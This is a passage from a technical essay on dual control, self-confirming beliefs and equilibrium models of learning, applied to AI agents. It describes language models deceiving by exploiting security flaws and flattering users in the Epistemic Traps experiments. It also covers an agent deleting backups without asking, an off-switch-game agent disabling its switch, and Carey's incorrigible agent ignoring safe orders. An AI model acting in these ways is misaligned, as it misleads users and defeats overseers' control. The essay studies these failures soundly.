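A second method keeps the cautious rule and adds a reward for information. *Adaptive dual control* (2002) describes it as adding a term to the loss for the quality of the estimates. For the boat, the agent could minimise

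(1 + 0.5u)² + u² + λ / (1 + u²),

where the last term is λ times the variance that will remain on b. With λ at 1 the answer is −0.66, almost exactly the best push. But nothing in the method says that λ should be 1, and an engineer has to find a good value by trial.

Bar-Shalom and Tse's rule estimates the value of information rather than assuming it. It computes a provisional plan, then expands the cost function to second order around that plan to estimate how much each future uncertainty will matter. A problem with six unknown constants and twenty steps took 45 seconds on a 1970s computer.

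Åström and Anders Helmersson computed the exact dual control law for a boat-like system in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986). In *Dual Control of an Integrator Using Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (1998), Cervin let the gain change over time and trained a small neural network to approximate the solution by estimating the future loss. This controller did much better than both the cautious and the certainty-equivalence controllers.

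Other researchers seek a worst-case guarantee instead of good average performance. No fixed gain can stabilise the boat if its offsets grow on their own and the sign of b is unknown. *Minimax optimal dual control* (2026) gives a controller with a guaranteed performance bound for such a system. The controller exploits one model when the data favour it clearly enough, and otherwise explores with randomised actions. Kjellqvist's *Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* covers a sensor that shows how far off the system is but not in which direction, as when someone aligns an antenna by signal strength. Its controller fixes the size of its response in advance, and learns, forgets and relearns the sign as it runs.

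### When probing is dangerous

A dual controller probes whenever the average benefit exceeds the average harm. This rule works poorly near a quay wall because a quadratic loss doesn't include the danger of hitting it. If the wall is again 3 metres and the boat 1 metre away, both east of the mark, an agent that does nothing has a 2.3 percent chance of being past the wall after the next gust. The cautious push lowers that chance to 2.1 percent, the best probing push raises it to 2.6 percent, and the certainty-equivalent push raises it to 9 percent.

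One remedy is to allow only pushes that are safe for every plausible engine. Suppose that gusts never exceed 1 metre and that b lies between −1.5 and 2.5. From 1 metre east, a westward push is safe up to about 0.67, which is just enough for the best probe. From 2 metres east, no push is safe in either direction, because any push might send the agent into the wall. So the agent does nothing, learns nothing, and waits for a gust to move it. The hard limit has produced turn-off again, where knowing the engine would be most useful.

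Methods for *safe exploration* try to avoid this by starting well inside the limits and working outwards. In SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues published in 2015, the agent begins with a setting it knows to be safe and assumes a limit on how fast danger can rise from one setting to the next. Suppose an engine is safe at vibration levels up to 10. It vibrates at 4 when the throttle is at 2, and each further unit of throttle adds at most 3, so throttle settings up to 4 must be safe. If the agent tries 4 and measures 7, it can go on to 5. With high probability, such an agent never tries an unsafe setting and ends up close to the best one it can reach by safe steps, but it will not reach a better setting if it would have to pass through unsafe ones to get there.

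In 2012, Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel proposed that an agent doing a task with many steps should explore only where it expects to be able to return. This rule excludes the trap states in which a small model error can halve the reward. It would also stop an agent from deleting backups to find out whether anyone objects.

Safe exploration lets an agent start out ignorant of many things, but both guarantees require its assumptions about smoothness or reversibility to be true. If the vibration can rise by 8 per unit, the supposedly safe test at a throttle of 4 could produce a level of 20. Moldovan and Abbeel's agent uses its own beliefs to estimate its chance of getting back, so it will take a step that it wrongly thinks is reversible.

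Careful probing also reveals almost nothing about some dangers. Suppose an agent wants to know whether deleting a set of backups does harm 1 percent of the time or 0.05 percent. A single harmless deletion is weak evidence, because the agent should expect one either way. It would take 314 in a row to shift the odds by a factor of twenty towards the lower figure, and if the higher figure is true, about three of 314 deletions would do harm. The agent could read the access logs instead, which takes little effort and destroys nothing. Where harm is rare and permanent, an agent should look for evidence that doesn't require it to perform the dangerous act, or leave the experiment to someone else, as Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent leaves it to a mentor.

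### Witsenhausen's counterexample

When two agents share a task, one agent's action can also give the other information. This is why a nonlinear rule can beat every linear one in Witsenhausen's 1968 problem, even though both agents know all the problem's constants.

Two pilots take turns to bring a boat to its mark. The first sees the boat's exact offset X₀, which has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and makes a push U₁ that costs fuel. The second pushes for free, but has only a noisy reading Y and can't talk to the first:

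X₁ = X₀ + U₁

Y = X₁ + N

X₂ = X₁ − U₂.

The noise N has variance 1. Both pilots want to minimise the same cost,

k² × average of U₁² + average of X₂²,

where k² is the price of fuel. In the standard benchmark, σ is 5 and k is 0.2.

If the first pilot does nothing, the second can estimate the offset from the reading and remove most of it, for a cost of 25/26, or about 0.96. If the first pilot removes the whole offset, the cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1. No pair of linear rules brings the cost noticeably below 0.96.

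Under Witsenhausen's own rule, the first pilot moves the boat to exactly +5 or −5, whichever is on the boat's current side. The boat's position then serves as a signal to the second pilot, who can almost always tell the two positions apart when the noise has size 1, and who then removes the offset completely. The cost is 0.404, nearly all of it fuel.

More signal positions save fuel, because the nearest one is closer. *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025) obtains a cost of 0.1712 with seven positions, at 0 and at about ±6, ±13 and ±20. Earlier searches had found that slightly sloped steps do better than flat ones, and had reached a cost of about 0.167 by 2017. The 2025 result and the 0.1736 from a 2026 search are both higher.

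*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026), which used AI tools for some of the derivations, proves exactly when linear rules are best. They always are when σ is at most ½. For larger σ, they are best only when k is at least a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, roughly ten times the benchmark's k. Below the threshold, the first pilot's best rule is nonlinear, and so irregular that the ratio of X₁ to X₀ does not settle to a fixed value as the offset grows. No formula from a very broad class of well-behaved functions can match this rule exactly, though simple rules may still perform almost as well.

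The gap between linear and nonlinear rules can be much wider than in the benchmark. Lu and Li cite a result by Mitter and Sahai that, for suitable constants, signalling can beat the best linear rule by any factor. *Zero Estimation Cost Strategy for Witsenhausen Counterexample with Causal Encoder* (2025) reports that, for some constants, a two-position signal also beats the best linear rule when the pilots repeat the task over a long sequence of offsets.

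Signals work only if both sides know the code. Suppose the first pilot moves the boat to ±5 while the second believes the first does nothing. The second multiplies each reading by 25/26, which would be right for an untouched boat, and the total loss is 1.37, worse than with no signalling. In the opposite case, the first pilot does nothing, but the second takes every reading for a signal and pushes by about 5. The total loss is then about 10. In both cases the pilots want the same thing and have the physics right. The added loss comes entirely from the second pilot's false belief about the first's policy.

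The same can happen to two software agents that share a server. If one renames files to mark them as finished, the other may treat a renamed file as new unless it knows what the name means. Testing each agent alone would not reveal the problem. One team also cannot build the second agent's estimator until another team has settled the first agent's policy, because the correct interpretation of the evidence depends on that policy.

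Most of the difficulty disappears if the agents share what they know. A second pilot who knew X₁ could cancel it at no cost, so the first pilot wouldn't need to signal. More generally, Yu-Chi Ho and K'ai-Ching Chu proved that for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, linear rules are again optimal if every agent whose observations depend on another's action also knows what the other knew when it acted. To meet this condition, the first pilot would pass on her exact reading as well as her push.

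## How a learning agent can settle on a false model

An agent that never probes its environment can collect data forever and still keep a false model. The agent's policy determines what it sees, and some false models correctly predict everything it will ever see under that policy.

### Many models fit the same data

Return to the boat with a perfect receiver. If the agent always pushes u = −kx, the boat moves by

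x(t+1) = (a − bk) x(t) + w(t).

The agent can learn only a − bk, the fraction of each offset that remains, from the readings, so good control can hide a model error. With a gain k of 0.5, half of each offset remains whether a and b are both 1 or are 0.8 and 0.6. *Statistical Learning Theory for Control* (2022) points out that this happens under every fixed rule of the form u = −kx, not just the best one. Control engineers call this the *closed-loop identification problem*.

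This would do little harm if a false belief led the agent to change its gain, because data from two different gains reveal both constants. But when effort and offsets have equal weight, 0.5 is also the best gain for a boat with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. An agent that holds this false belief therefore has no reason to change anything. When the true values are both 1, there is one such self-confirming belief for every gain between 0 and 1:

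| Believed a | Believed b | Gain the agent uses | Fraction remaining, predicted and actual | Average cost, predicted and actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.817 | 0.087 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.382 | 1.62 |
| 2.07 | 2.34 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.71 |

The agent in the top row thinks that its engine is very weak and that the boat drifts back towards the mark by itself. In fact, only the engine brings it back. The agent's cost is 79 percent higher than necessary, but its forecasts of that cost are exactly right. Under beliefs with still smaller gains, the cost rises without limit.

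Each gain in the table has only one belief that confirms it, and the best gain's belief is the true one. So every false belief of this sort makes the boat perform worse than it could. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) gives a version of this result for many variables. If the matrix that carries the state forward has full rank, an agent whose average loss approaches the best possible must also end up with the right model.

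The exception is when effort carries no penalty, because errors that multiply a and b by the same factor are then harmless. Praly, Lin and Kumar (1989) describe a 1985 proof by Becker, Kumar and Wei that one adaptive controller settles on a random multiple of the true values. In *Controller Identifiability*, Liu (2026) works out how much it matters whether undetected errors are harmless. When the agent starts near a known model, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of steps if all nearby models that look the same under the best controller also have it as their best controller, and with the square root otherwise.

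### Adaptive controllers that stop learning

In the 1970s, control theorists asked whether an agent that keeps re-estimating its model would escape such beliefs. In 1974, Petr Mandl studied an agent that always acts on the model that best fits its data. He showed that the agent finds the true model if any two candidate models make different predictions for every action in every state. But this condition is very demanding. It fails for a gambler with two slot machines, since two models can agree about one machine and disagree about the other.

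Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, dropped the condition. Their agent has a finite list of models that includes the true one, and a control rule for each. At every step it picks the most likely model and applies that model's rule. They proved that its estimate converges to a single model, but that model is guaranteed to match the truth only under the rule the agent ends up using. Suppose the boat's agent considers only (0.8, 0.6) and the true pair (1, 1), and starts with the first, whose rule uses a gain of 0.5. With that gain, both models predict that half of each offset will remain, so no reading ever makes one model more likely than the other.

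The remedy came from Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*. Their argument, as Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, retell it, is short. Let J(m, π) be the average reward of policy π in model m. Suppose that the agent settles on a false model m′ and the policy π′ that is best for it. The model's predictions are right under that policy, so

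best reward in m′ = J(m′, π′) = J(m\*, π′) ≤ best reward in m\*.

So a false model that survives can never make the agent's prospects look better than they are. In the table above, every false belief predicts a cost above 1.62, the lowest the agent could achieve.

Since the error is always in the same direction, the agent can correct for it. Kumar and Becker multiply the likelihood of each model by a bonus that is larger for models with a higher best possible reward. The bonus has to keep growing, or chance could leave the agent with a poor model. It also has to grow more slowly than the data, or the agent would keep believing false models that promise high rewards. An agent might try the pair (0, 1), under which the boat returns to the mark by itself. It would stop its engine, see the boat drift away, and soon reject the pair. In the long run, an agent using this method does as well as one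 that knows the true model. Campi and Kumar extended the method to linear-quadratic-Gaussian problems with infinitely many candidate models.

Researchers now call this approach "optimism in the face of uncertainty". The agent acts on an optimistic model and learns from being wrong, whereas a dual controller computes what an experiment is worth. This is a bad way to handle backups, because if the agent isn't sure whether deletion does harm 1 percent or 0.05 percent of the time, the bonus favours 0.05 percent, and the agent deletes. Mete and colleagues prove that the total regret of their version grows only with the logarithm of time, but they assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, which is false in a world with permanent losses.

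Kumar and Becker's inequality is also partly reassuring. If the true model is on the agent's list, lasting errors should mostly concern things the agent doesn't do, because an agent that overrates an act will perform it, see the results and correct itself, but may never try an act it underrates. But the correction works only if the agent sees the harm. If nobody tells it that they needed the backups, its records fit every possible probability of harm equally well, and it can keep deleting backups with a false belief about the risk.

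### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Economists have a general definition for beliefs and actions that support each other. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, describe an agent with a set of models, each labelled θ, and a policy σ that takes action x with probability σ(x). They measure how badly a model fits by

K(σ, θ) = sum over x of σ(x) × D(x, θ),

where D(x, θ) is the relative entropy between the true results of action x and the results that θ predicts. A policy is a *Berk-Nash equilibrium* if it is best given some belief, and that belief gives weight only to models with the lowest K. Because σ(x) multiplies each term, an action that the agent never takes puts no constraint on its beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the behaviour of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

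This definition covers two different problems. The boat's agent had the true model on its list, but its false belief fitted the data perfectly, so K was zero. Economists call this a *self-confirming equilibrium*, and a well-chosen experiment would end it. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) shows how common such beliefs can be. In one example, results average 10 plus 10 times the agent's action, and the agent's best action is whatever it believes the second number to be. An agent that believes the numbers are 34 and 4 chooses 4 and expects 34 + 4 × 4 = 50, which matches the true average of 10 + 10 × 4. Other pairs of numbers also produce a matching prediction, and together these pairs form a curve.

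An agent with a misspecified model has a worse problem, because no model on its list fits and experiments may not help. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of an instructor, taken from a story told by psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. A student performs, the instructor praises or criticises, and the student performs again. The two performances are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so her comments have no effect. But the instructor doesn't know that an unusually good performance is usually followed by a more ordinary one, so she attributes every change to her comments.

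She wants her students to do well, and she dislikes insincere comments. If she knew the truth, she would criticise the worse half of performances. Suppose an insincere comment reduces her utility by 1.81 times the size of the performance it misjudges. In equilibrium she criticises every performance below 1, which is 84 percent of them. Students she criticises improve by 0.29 on average and those she praises get worse by 1.53, so her experience seems to justify her harshness. She constantly tries both praise and criticism, so her error doesn't persist for lack of experimentation. If the penalty for insincerity is small enough, she criticises everyone.

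A misspecified model can also keep an agent from settling on any one action. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a shop sells an average of 34 items at a price of 2, and 2 items at a price of 10. The owner believes that sales fall in a straight line as the price rises, but she considers only lines that are slightly too flat. If she always charges 2, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 at the high price, so she switches. If she always charges 10, the lines that fit predict that the low price would earn more, so she switches back. In the only equilibrium, she chooses at random and charges 2 with probability 35/36. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) cites a 1991 result by Yaw Nyarko that such a seller can cycle forever. Even then, *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) proves that, under some conditions, the proportions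 of time she charges each price can settle only at equilibrium values.

Some misspecified models do no harm. Suppose that the tax on an income z is z²/10, that income equals effort on average, and that effort x costs x²/2. One worker wrongly assumes that every extra unit of income is taxed at the same rate, and she estimates that rate from her own tax bills. She chooses an effort of 0.83, which is the best choice under the actual tax law. Another worker mistakes her average tax rate for the rate on extra income and chooses 0.91, which is too high. Both have false models, but the first worker correctly estimates the tax rate on extra income at the effort she chooses, and that rate is the only quantity that determines her choice.

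None of these agents suspects that its model is wrong. Formenti notes that in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, only the outside analyst considers that the model may be misspecified.

### An agent that can't imagine the true risk

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to AI in *Epistemic Traps*. They argue that sycophancy, hallucination and deception in language models are rational responses to false world models, and that this is why training fails to remove them.

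Their model of deception has two actions. Honesty pays V_H for certain. Deception pays V_S if it succeeds and V_F if somebody catches the agent, with V_S > V_H > V_F. The two actions are equally good when the risk of getting caught is

critical risk = (V_S − V_H) / (V_S − V_F).

This is the threshold g / (g + L) from the backups example, with V_S − V_H as the gain g and V_H − V_F as the loss L.

Suppose an agent gets 10 for successful deception, 5 for honesty and −10 for getting caught. The critical risk of getting caught, above which honesty is better, is 5/20, or 0.25. If the true risk is 0.4, deception is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, so the agent should be honest. But if the agent can only consider risks up to 0.2, its belief settles at 0.2 as it deceives and gets caught, because that is the closest value to 0.4 it can consider. It then expects 6 from deception, which is more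 than 5, so it keeps deceiving and gets an average of 2. After 100 attempts and 40 failures, the results are about 35,000 times as likely under a risk of 0.4 as under 0.2, but the agent can't correct its belief because it can't consider 0.4.

Xu and colleagues distinguish three cases by comparing the agent's range of possible beliefs with the critical risk. They use *Berk-Nash rationalizability*, a looser idea than equilibrium, also from Esponda and Pouzo. Start with every action and strike out any that isn't best under some belief the agent could learn from the remaining ones. Then repeat until nothing more drops out. With the payoffs above and a true risk of 0.4, the cases look like this:

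| Risks the agent can imagine | Belief after much deception | Equilibrium action | Actions that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.2 | deception | deception |
| 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.4 | honesty | both |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.4 | honesty | honesty |

In the middle case, deception survives because an honest agent gets no evidence about the risk that could contradict an optimistic belief. Xu and colleagues call this "brittle alignment". The theorem they rely on shows that every action the agent keeps returning to must survive, but it doesn't guarantee that a surviving action will last. If a Bayesian agent remembered everything and considered every risk in the range possible, it would learn from repeated deception that the risk is 0.4 and stop. It can therefore deceive only a limited number of times, and would have to forget its failures to start again.

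### The deception experiment

Xu and colleagues tested these cases on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. In each of 50 rounds, the model chose between exploiting a security flaw and reporting it. The reward was 10 for reporting, 100 for a successful exploit and −100 for a failed one, so the critical risk was 0.45. They varied the true risk from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, ran each setting ten times, and showed the model only its last ten rounds.

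The "overconfident" agents exploited the flaw nearly every time, even when the true risk was close to 1. At a risk of exactly 1, an agent that exploits the flaw in all 50 rounds loses 5,000 points, while reporting it would have earned 500. The "pessimistic" agents almost never exploited it, even at zero risk. The "conflicted" agents exploited it less often as the risk rose, but often didn't stop completely above 0.45.

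Xu and colleagues take this as strong support for the theory, but they used prompts to give the agents their beliefs. They told the overconfident agent to play a hacker who puts the risk below 10 percent, and added "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". They told the pessimistic agent to play a cautious security researcher and gave it the instruction "Safety is your highest priority", which changes the agent's values as well as its beliefs. The results show that the models stayed in role when the evidence contradicted their assigned beliefs. That matters in practice, but it isn't evidence that models acquire such beliefs in training. A cleaner test would give all the agents the same role and priorities and vary only what they know about the risk.

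In the middle case, the continued exploitation above the threshold could also come from the agent's ten-round memory. After ten rounds of reporting, an agent no longer sees any of its failures, so it may try the exploit again.

### Whose fault is the deception?

The deceptive agent prefers successful deception to honesty. Suppose the payoffs are 10 for successful deception, 5 for honesty and −10 for getting caught, and the agent knows the true risk of getting caught. If the risk is 0.1, deception is worth 8, so the agent deceives even with a perfect model of the world. If the risk is 0.4, the agent stays honest, but only to avoid getting caught.

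If successful deception is worth 4 to the agent instead of 10, the agent prefers honesty even when nobody would find out. The critical risk becomes (4 − 5) / (4 + 10), which is negative, so no belief about detection, however mistaken, can make deception worthwhile. In this model, good values are enough for honesty, and a false belief matters only when the values are already bad. Xu and colleagues' claim that safety is "an internal property of the agent's priors" therefore holds only for an agent that wants to deceive.

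The same mathematics would apply to a well-meaning agent if "getting caught" were replaced with "hurting somebody". The agent that deleted backups because it never considered a chance of harm above 0.0008 was stuck in the same way. This case is more worrying for anyone who relies on good values, but Xu and colleagues don't present it.

### Approval and belief in the sycophancy model

In their model of sycophancy, a user says something false and the agent either agrees or corrects the user. The user then approves or doesn't. Let p_S be the chance of approval after agreeing and p_H the chance after an honest correction. The agent assumes that these chances add up to 1, so it believes θ for agreeing and 1 − θ for correcting. If it agrees a share s of the time, the best-fitting value is

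θ = s × p_S + (1 − s) × (1 − p_H).

Suppose that users approve of 60 percent of agreements and 90 percent of corrections. An agent that always agrees learns θ = 0.6, concludes that users would approve of only 40 percent of corrections, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects learns θ = 0.1 and keeps correcting. If users approve of less than half of each kind of answer, say 20 and 40 percent, each policy makes the other look better, and the agent switches back and forth. Honesty is the only policy the agent can settle on when users approve of more than half of corrections and less than half of agreements. Xu and colleagues get the same result for hallucination by replacing agreement with fluent falsehood.

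In this model, the agent's utility depends only on approval, not on whether the user ends up with a true belief. Xu and colleagues prove that an agent with a correct model is honest only if p_H is greater than p_S. If users prefer agreement, better knowledge makes the agent flatter them more reliably.

We can therefore separate sycophancy caused by the objective from sycophancy caused by the false model. If all possible pairs of approval rates are drawn as a square, sycophancy can survive in three quarters of it. In half of the square, p_S is greater than p_H, so a fully informed agent would flatter too, and the objective is the cause. Only in the remaining quarter is the false model the cause. The false model can also keep an agent honest. If users approve of 90 percent of agreements and 60 percent of corrections, an agent that starts out honest learns θ = 0.4 and stays honest, although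 flattery would get it more approval.

The sycophancy experiment used the same six models. Users made claims such as "the earth is flat", and the prompt told the model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score". Xu and colleagues varied the approval rates for correcting the user and for agreeing across a ten-by-ten grid, again with 50 rounds, ten runs and a ten-round memory. Models rarely agreed with the user when approval was likely for corrections and unlikely for agreement, and nearly always agreed in the opposite case. Results varied widely when both rates were high, and models switched between correcting and agreeing most often when both were low.

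This fits the theory, but it also fits the much simpler rule of repeating an answer that won approval and changing one that didn't. An agent that follows this rule switches in 80 percent of rounds if both approval rates are 20 percent, and in 20 percent of rounds if both are 80 percent. It doesn't need to believe that the two rates add up to 1. Xu and colleagues say that their results rule out standard equilibrium models, but they compare against an agent that already knows the approval rates. They would need to compare against one that has to learn both rates separately from ten rounds of data.

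### Designing beliefs for safety

Xu and colleagues propose *Subjective Model Engineering*, which means building agents that can't form the beliefs that would justify unsafe acts. One way is to add a separate module whose risk estimate can never fall below a fixed floor. Other ways are to train the agent on more examples of failure and caution, or to find the circuits in its network that represent the risk and disable their low settings. If the floor is above the critical risk, the agent stays honest whatever happens.

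The right floor depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 10, 5 and −10, a floor of 0.3 is enough. If the payoff for successful deception is 100 instead of 10, the critical risk rises to 0.86, and an agent with a floor of 0.3 and a true risk of 0.4 would deceive. The designer of the agent's beliefs therefore has to know what the agent values and how much it could gain by deceiving.

A floor also removes information the agent needs. An agent that can't report a risk below 25 percent treats risks of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5 as equal, so it loses its reason to choose the safer act. Exaggerating the danger of acting can make inaction seem like the safer choice when it isn't. Suppose a software update has a 1 percent chance of breaking a server, leaving the server alone has a 10 percent chance of letting in an attacker, and either outcome would mean a loss of 100. An agent with accurate beliefs installs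 the update and expects to lose 1. If a floor of 25 percent applies to updates, the agent leaves the server alone and expects to lose 10.

Designers can get the same protection more simply by forbidding the agent to deceive. It then behaves like an agent that can never believe deception is worthwhile, but it can still estimate risks correctly and report them to its overseers. Similarly, the guardrail in Xu and colleagues' risk module could use a cautious estimate to block actions while the agent's own forecasts stay accurate. Bengio and colleagues take this approach when they use the highest plausible estimate of harm.

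Deliberate pessimism makes most sense for a small class of permanent harms where the designers know the threshold and inaction is safe. Even then, they have to decide which acts belong to the class. Xu and colleagues would call a system safe only if no unsafe action survives the elimination procedure, which they present as a stricter standard than that of Dalrymple and colleagues. But running the procedure requires knowing the agent's whole set of possible beliefs and how the world really responds to each action. Anyone who knew how the world responds could give the agent a correct model instead.

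## When the agent is wrong about what its operator wants

An agent can be wrong about its operator's wishes just as it can be wrong about its engine. If its objective is to do what the operator wants, it has to estimate those wishes too. As with the boat, the designer can either build the part that estimates separately from the part that acts or build one part that does both.

### Learning the goal first or learning it on the job

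*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. A reward function gives a score to everything that could happen. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* recalls that researchers once discussed a naive plan to infer a reward function from a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise it. This plan separates estimation from control, so one module estimates what people want and another optimises that estimate.

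The separation sometimes makes no difference. If an agent can't learn any more about its reward function, it can replace all its guesses with their average and behave exactly the same, which is certainty equivalence again. Suppose an agent thinks that an act is worth +1 to its operator with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.2, so it acts. But if it could ask first, the average would leave out the fact that asking could remove a 40 percent chance of doing harm.

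In an *assistance game*, the agent learns while it acts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who introduced one version with colleagues in 2016, described the setup on the podcast AXRP (2021). A person and an AI system share a goal, but only the person knows what it is, and the system has to learn it through their interaction. This is a dual control problem in which the unknown is the person's goal.

Rohin Shah and colleagues compared the two designs in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), and Shah described one of their examples on the podcast TalkRL. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistive robot makes the crust, waits for Alice to come home, asks her about the filling and finishes the pie. A robot with separate modules can't form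 this plan, because its planner can't choose to ask a question or plan on learning more later. It has to either guess the filling or wait until Alice is back to start baking.

A separate learning module also can't determine which questions matter. It might ask Alice where she would hide if aliens landed, since the answer is part of her preferences. An assistive robot asks only about things its plans depend on. It can also learn in the middle of a task. For instance, it might notice Alice collecting ingredients for a pie and fetch the mixing bowl. The two designs become equivalent if all communication happens before any action.

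Shah compares ideal agents, but real ones run into the same difficulty as exact dual control. *AssistanceZero* (2025) attempts larger games than the simple ones researchers had studied before. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a repeated game in which the person sees the state of the world and the assistant sees only the person's actions, rather like Witsenhausen's two pilots. They give the first efficient learning algorithms with proven guarantees. They also prove that it is hard to guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, of the best joint result.

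### Why an uncertain agent accepts an off switch

An agent that is still learning what its operator wants has a reason to let the operator stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot with three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the act and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

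Take the act that is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. A human who always judges correctly allows the good act and stops the bad one, so

value of acting = 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2

value of deferring = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

Now suppose that the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whichever kind of act it is. She then allows the good act with probability 1 − e and the bad one with probability e:

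value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e.

This is more than 0.2 only if e is below 0.4, the agent's own chance of being wrong if it acts. So in this game, the agent defers when it thinks the human's judgement is more reliable than its own.

If the human never errs, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the agent thinks the act could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never has negative value. The argument holds only if the human's choice depends on what the act is worth. If the agent expects to be switched off at random half the time, waiting is worth only 0.1 and the agent does better to disable the switch.

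An agent can be uncertain about an act's value because it is unsure of the facts, as well as because it is unsure what its operator wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that knows exactly what the human values may still lack a fact that she has, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. An off switch can therefore protect against a mistaken world model too. The agent described earlier puts the chance of harm from deleting backups at 0.0005 when it is really 0.01. If it can ask an owner who always knows whether deletion would do harm, and asking loses nothing, it expects 0.9995 from asking and 0.5 from deleting, so it asks. At the real chance of harm, the average result is then a gain of 0.99 instead of a loss of 9, although the agent's belief is as wrong as before.

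This protection weakens if interrupting the owner with a question causes some loss. The agent expects a question to save it 999 × 0.0005, or about 0.5, so it won't ask if the loss from interrupting is greater than that. An agent that puts the chance of harm at one in 100,000 will ask only if that loss is at most 0.01, and one that is certain the deletion is harmless won't ask if there is any loss.

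Deferring can also be the wrong choice. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. In a more realistic model from the same paper, people err mostly when little is at stake. With one setting of this model, they choose wrongly 27 percent of the time when the act is worth 1 or −1, but less than 1 percent of the time when it is worth 5 or −5.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as uncertain as possible either, because an agent that knows too little about what people want can't pick a sensible action to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the agent is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that extra uncertainty does more damage when the agent has more options to choose from. They also assume that the human's decision is the agent's only source of information about the goal. If the agent had another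 source, it might gain by disabling its off switch, learning more, and then deciding for itself.

### When the agent misjudges the person

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left wrong models to future work, but the small example already shows what they can do. Suppose that the act is really good with probability 0.6 and the human really errs 10 percent of the time, so that deferring is worth 0.5:

| Believed chance that the act is good | Believed human error rate | Expected from acting | Expected from deferring | What the agent does | True result |
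|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | defers | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.85 | acts | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | acts | 0.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.94 | defers | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 | switches itself off | 0 |

An agent that overrates its own judgement or underrates the human's stops deferring, unless it still trusts the human's judgement more than its own.

A robot that receives many orders can use them to learn what the person wants. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if such a robot has the right model and acts optimally on it, it does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person sometimes gives bad orders. This advantage comes entirely from disobedience, so it depends on whether the robot can recognise a bad order.

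A robot that doesn't know about something the person cares about will mistake good orders for bad ones. Suppose a travel assistant considers only price and speed. One flight is cheap and fast, one is expensive and slow, and one is in the middle on both. The user orders the middle flight because it is the only one with wheelchair access. No weighting of price and speed makes that flight the best of the three, so the assistant books a different one. In simulations with ten actions to choose from, Milli and colleagues found that robots that left out relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots that considered extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still learned the right preferences eventually.

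Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs a more dangerous case. An agent can take a risky act worth 2 − 52θ or a safe one worth 1. The human knows whether θ is 0 or 1, while the agent thinks the two are equally likely. In 10 percent of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the agent believe the risky act is worth 2 + 52θ. This agent expects either 2 or 54 from the risky act, so it prefers that act whatever θ is. It therefore learns nothing about θ from an order to take the safe act. It treats the order as one of the rare mistakes it expects people to make, and takes the risky act anyway.

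The human loses 50 when the formula is wrong and θ is 1. This happens 5 percent of the time, so it lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5, while all the other cases together raise it by at most 1.45. Adding an off button doesn't help, because the faulty agent ignores it for the same reason. The agent is uncertain about its goal, as the off-switch theorem requires, but only about θ, not about the formula that contains it. So its model of what the human wants is misspecified, and more orders won't correct it.

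Carey chose the 10 percent error rate as an illustration, not as an estimate of how often programmers make such mistakes, and his objection doesn't depend on the number. People most need an off switch when something has gone wrong that the designers didn't foresee, and the agent's uncertainty may not cover that fault either.

### How factual errors turn into errors about values

To infer preferences from behaviour, an agent needs a model of how people turn the one into the other. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write this model as f and the way people really choose as g. If R\* is the true reward function, the agent observes g(R\*) and settles on a reward function R that satisfies

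f(R) = g(R\*).

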